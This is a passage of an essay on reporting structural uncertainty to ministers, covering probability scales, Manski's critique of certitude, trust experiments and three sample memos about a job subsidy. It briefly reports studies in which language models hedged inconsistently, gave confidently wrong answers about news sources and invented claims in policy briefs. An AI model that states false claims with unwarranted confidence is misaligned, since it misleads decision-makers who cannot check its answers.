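Authors and analysts also use the scales unevenly. In the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report, the physical scientists mostly used likelihood, the group on impacts mostly used confidence, and the group on cutting emissions mostly used the terms for evidence and agreement. A former American analyst recalls in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used ODNI's framework. The analyst says the framework demands distinctions of five percentage points and proposes four broad bands instead. This criticism overstates the precision required, since five of the seven bands are 10 to 25 points wide. The problem is older than the current standard. The CIA recounts that the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages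 in two of its main product lines in January 1976.

An AI adviser could apply a fixed scale of probability terms in every report, but it won't do so by default. Ulmer and colleagues found that how five commercial language models used hedging words depended heavily on the subject and the conversation, with calibration errors of up to 44%. Printing the probability next to each term would at least show readers what the adviser meant.

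### Manski's case against "incredible certitude"

Official forecasts often contain no expression of doubt. The economist Charles Manski calls this incredible certitude, meaning firm predictions that depend on unsupported assumptions. Manski (2026), in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, lists three practices that contribute to it. Conventional certitude is a prediction that people generally accept as true but that may be false. Dueling certitudes are contradictory predictions from analysts who make different assumptions. The third is choosing assumptions to reach a conclusion decided in advance.

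Manski's standard example is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what proposed American laws would cost. In 2010, it told the Speaker of the House that the health-care legislation would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and it gave no range. Manski (2014) proposes that the CBO publish a low and a high estimate for each bill. He admits that the office has an admirable reputation for impartiality and that it might be best to leave its practice alone. But he worries that Congress will eventually stop taking its estimates at face value, and he argues that it should change its practice before someone declares that "the emperor has no clothes".

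An interval helps only if it covers the doubtful assumptions. Low and high scores from Model A alone would be 4,100 and 11,900 jobs, a range that excludes the estimates from both other models. Manski's own research suggests a better way to build the interval, because his bounds show how the findings weaken as the analyst drops assumptions. For the subsidy, an adviser who assumes no displacement gets 8,000 jobs. Allowing for displacement up to the level in Model B gives 2,000 to 8,000, and allowing for everything in Model C gives -4,000 to 8,000. The minister can see from these three results how much each assumption changes the estimate.

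Manski's latest example of dueling certitudes is a pair of American climate reports from 2025. Five scientists known as contrarians wrote one for the Department of Energy, and sixteen researchers wrote the other for the National Academies. The National Academies report concludes that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare, but it doesn't discuss the cost of cutting emissions and hardly quantifies its uncertainty. The Department of Energy report does give numbers. It says that immediate, aggressive controls become more imperative if doubling carbon dioxide warms the planet by more than 4.5°C, and that no controls are economically justified if the warming is below 2.0°C. Both thresholds fall within the range it reports for climate models, 1.8°C to 5.7°C.

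Stating thresholds looks like a good way to report structural uncertainty, but it doesn't prevent advocacy. According to Manski, the same authors also make a "relentless effort" to portray mainstream research as biased, and they dismiss American climate policy for a separate reason, that its direct effect on the global climate would be too small to detect.

Manski's charge of conventional certitude is weaker. He applies it to the American Meteorological Society's statement that those who study the evidence "overwhelmingly agree" about climate change. Wide agreement can mean that the evidence is strong, and Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to state such findings as facts. A critic has to identify an unsupported assumption to show that certainty is unjustified.

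### Does admitting uncertainty lower trust?

Officials often fear that communicating uncertainty reduces public trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. One group saw only a number, another also saw a range, and a third saw the number with a sentence saying there was "some uncertainty" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number was 4.52 on a seven-point scale when it appeared alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Only the drop with the sentence was statistically significant. The sentence also reduced trust in the people who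 wrote the report, from 4.55 to 4.19, while the range did not.

Across the four experiments, ranges lowered trust in the numbers by 0.15 standard deviations and explicit verbal statements of uncertainty lowered it by 0.55. The pattern was similar for migration, a much more contested subject, and people's attitudes to immigration didn't change how they reacted to the uncertainty. On the BBC site, some readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% and others saw the same rate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Those who saw the range considered the number slightly less certain but trusted both it and the statisticians just as much.

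This is good evidence that governments can publish ranges without losing the public's trust. It is less reassuring for structural uncertainty, which usually has to be explained in words. However, the sentence in the experiment didn't explain why the number might be wrong or by how much. Van der Bles and colleagues didn't test a sentence that gives the reader something specific to check, such as "The estimate assumes that competitors lose no workers."

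The researchers also found that adding only "estimated" or "around" to a number didn't convey any uncertainty. When they halved or doubled the width of a range, readers didn't see the number as significantly more or less certain. The researchers suggest that people couldn't tell whether a range was wide without some context. A minister might therefore react much the same way to Model A's interval as to one more than twice as wide that includes all three models.

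If Model A's estimate deserves less trust than the minister gives it, a report that lowers that trust has worked, so trust also isn't the right goal by itself. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* reports a trial of announcements about COVID-19 vaccines. It concludes that sounding certain can bring benefits at first but does damage in the long run if the certainty wasn't justified. The uncertain announcement combined a range with an explanation and other wording, so the trial can't show which part helped.

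Readers also can't tell from an AI system's tone when to trust it. Ulmer and colleagues cite a test from March 2025 in which ChatGPT gave wrong answers about the sources of news articles 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses.

The testers could look up the right answers, but a minister can't do that for a forecast about the subsidy. Benk and Sokol argue that matching people's trust to an AI system's accuracy makes sense only when someone can establish the correct answer. For open-ended decisions, they want AI systems to also help people work out their goals and options.

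### Evidence quality and expert disagreement

A report could also convey structural uncertainty by describing the quality of the evidence or how far experts disagree. Researchers have tested these approaches much less. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* calls the strength of the underlying evidence "indirect uncertainty" and finds that official statisticians mostly put it in caveats, which readers may never see. Van der Bles and colleagues left the effects of indirect uncertainty for future research.

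There is a little evidence on how people respond to disagreement among experts. According to *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026), people who are told in a survey how far economic forecasters disagree change their best guess as well as how uncertain they are. A minister who reads that economists disagree about the subsidy might therefore expect fewer jobs from it, even if the adviser only meant to widen the range.

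Agreement among AI advisers can be mistaken for skill. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) found that a council of AI advisers made smaller errors in forecasting prices when its members agreed, but they agreed when prices were about to move little and were no more skilful at those times. Their average error was 10.31 percentage points in the quarter of cases where they disagreed least and 21.05 in the quarter where they disagreed most. Forecasting no change in the same cases gave errors of 9.89 and 21.15. "All our AI advisers agreed" is therefore not a substitute for an account of the evidence.

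Few experiments, if any, test how readers respond specifically to doubt about a model's structure, and there is little evidence about officials. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* notes that laboratory studies of stated economic uncertainty tested students. Van der Bles and colleagues tested the general public, but on uncertainty about facts such as last quarter's unemployment, not about rival accounts of what a policy would do.

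### Three memos about the subsidy

An AI adviser could report the subsidy to the minister in at least three ways. The shortest memo gives one number:

> The subsidy will create an estimated 8,000 jobs. We recommend full expansion.

Most readers will take "estimated" as no warning at all. The next memo adds an interval:

> The subsidy will create 8,000 jobs (95% confidence interval: 4,100 to 11,900). We recommend full expansion.

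This is more informative about sampling error but may do more harm, because the interval appears to cover all the uncertainty, and readers tend to trust a number with a range about as much as one without. An interval that included all three models, from -6,900 to 10,900, would be more honest, but the minister couldn't learn from it why the range was so wide or what to do about it.

The third memo is a structured report:

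> The employment records do not show whether the subsidy would create or destroy jobs. The answer depends mainly on how many workers and customers subsidised firms take from their competitors. Model A assumes that other firms lose nothing, and estimates that full expansion would add 8,000 jobs (95% interval 4,100 to 11,900). Model B assumes that competitors lose some jobs, and estimates that it would add 2,000 (-1,900 to 5,900). Model C assumes that competitors lose many jobs and that the taxes that pay for the scheme cost more, and estimates that it would destroy 4,000 (100 to 7,900). Full expansion is the best option under Models A and B, and no programme is best under Model C. Full expansion is best if it would add more than 1,000 jobs, no programme is best if full expansion would destroy more than 1,000, and a pilot is best in between. These limits value the lessons from a pilot at 500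 jobs. We did not examine whether firms would relabel existing jobs to claim the subsidy. If they did, all three estimates would be too high. Employment figures for unsubsidised competitors would show whether Model A is wrong, and a pilot in a few towns could provide them within a year. The pilot could not show the effect of a national tax rise, which only Model C includes.

It fits on one page and contains no hedging words. It also follows the IPCC's rule for effects that could be positive or negative, because the table gives the conditions for each.

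The memo makes no recommendation, which some ministers would consider evasive. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. The adviser could add: "We think there is a 30% chance that Model C is right, and that A and B are equally likely. This favours full expansion. We have low confidence in these weights because they come from studies of smaller schemes." The likelihood and the confidence are in separate sentences, and a reader who disagrees with the 30% can still use the rest of the memo.

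The section on what the adviser didn't examine is the hardest to write, since nobody can list every omission. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026) suggests a partial check for central banks. Analysts try to reproduce each committee member's forecast as a mixture of the bank's scenarios, and a large gap between the forecast and the closest mixture shows that a scenario is missing. If an economist expects the subsidy to lead to a loss of 9,000 jobs, no mixture of the three models' central estimates can match that forecast. The adviser should ask the economist why, and might hear about relabelled jobs.

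Language models may need a fixed template to write such a memo. *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) found that policy briefs written by language models often left out a study's methods and main numbers, invented claims or gave vague recommendations. Newer language models probably do better. But the paper's benchmark compares each brief with one by the study's own authors, who had no particular reason to present rival models. An AI adviser could therefore score well on it and still omit Models B and C. With a template, an empty row for the rival models would be easy to spot.

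### The objection that ministers want one number

Many officials would prefer the first memo. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* acknowledges that most policymakers are more comfortable with single, undisputed numbers, but adds that a long list of every possible uncertainty won't help them either. It proposes reporting the uncertainties that matter most to the decision. For the subsidy, that means explaining displacement and taxes and leaving the treatment of the largest firms to an appendix.

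The minister doesn't have to repeat the whole memo in public. *Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy* reports interviews about minimum alcohol prices in Britain. One academic wanted ministers only to acknowledge that their figure came from a model, partly because ministers would otherwise be open to criticism if the prediction failed. The academic didn't expect them to say "40 fewer deaths plus or minus 35".

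Officials sometimes insist on a yes or no. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* sets out the European Food Safety Authority's answer to this. Calling a food "safe" already implies some acceptable level of certainty, so if officials define that level, scientists can answer without qualification. A minister could, for example, decide in advance to expand the subsidy only if the chance of losing jobs is below 10%. With weights from 0.1 to 0.7 on each model, that chance is at least 13%, so the adviser can answer "no" even though it can't say which model is right.

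The worry that politicians will exploit the doubt is harder to answer. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* acknowledges that political actors can use uncertainty to delay action or to attack scientists whose findings they dislike. Opponents of the subsidy could quote the loss of 4,000 jobs from the third memo, and supporters could quote the gain of 8,000. The memo's wording can't prevent this. But each number comes with an assumption that the other side can challenge, so the argument can at least move on to displacement. If the adviser sends the first memo and displacement then appears, critics can dismiss the whole analysis. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they proved wrong, while trust in people who had hedged lasted better.

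Ministers can also act on a threshold more easily than on a general caveat. For example, if subsidised firms gain 8,000 jobs but their competitors lose more than 7,000 as a result, full expansion is no longer the best option, even before counting the taxes. Officials could measure whether competitors' losses exceed that number.

This reply is plausible but needs testing. Researchers could give each official one of the three memos at random, then ask which option they would choose, what their choice depends on and what data they would collect next. A week later, the researchers could show all the officials evidence of displacement and measure which of them still trust the adviser.
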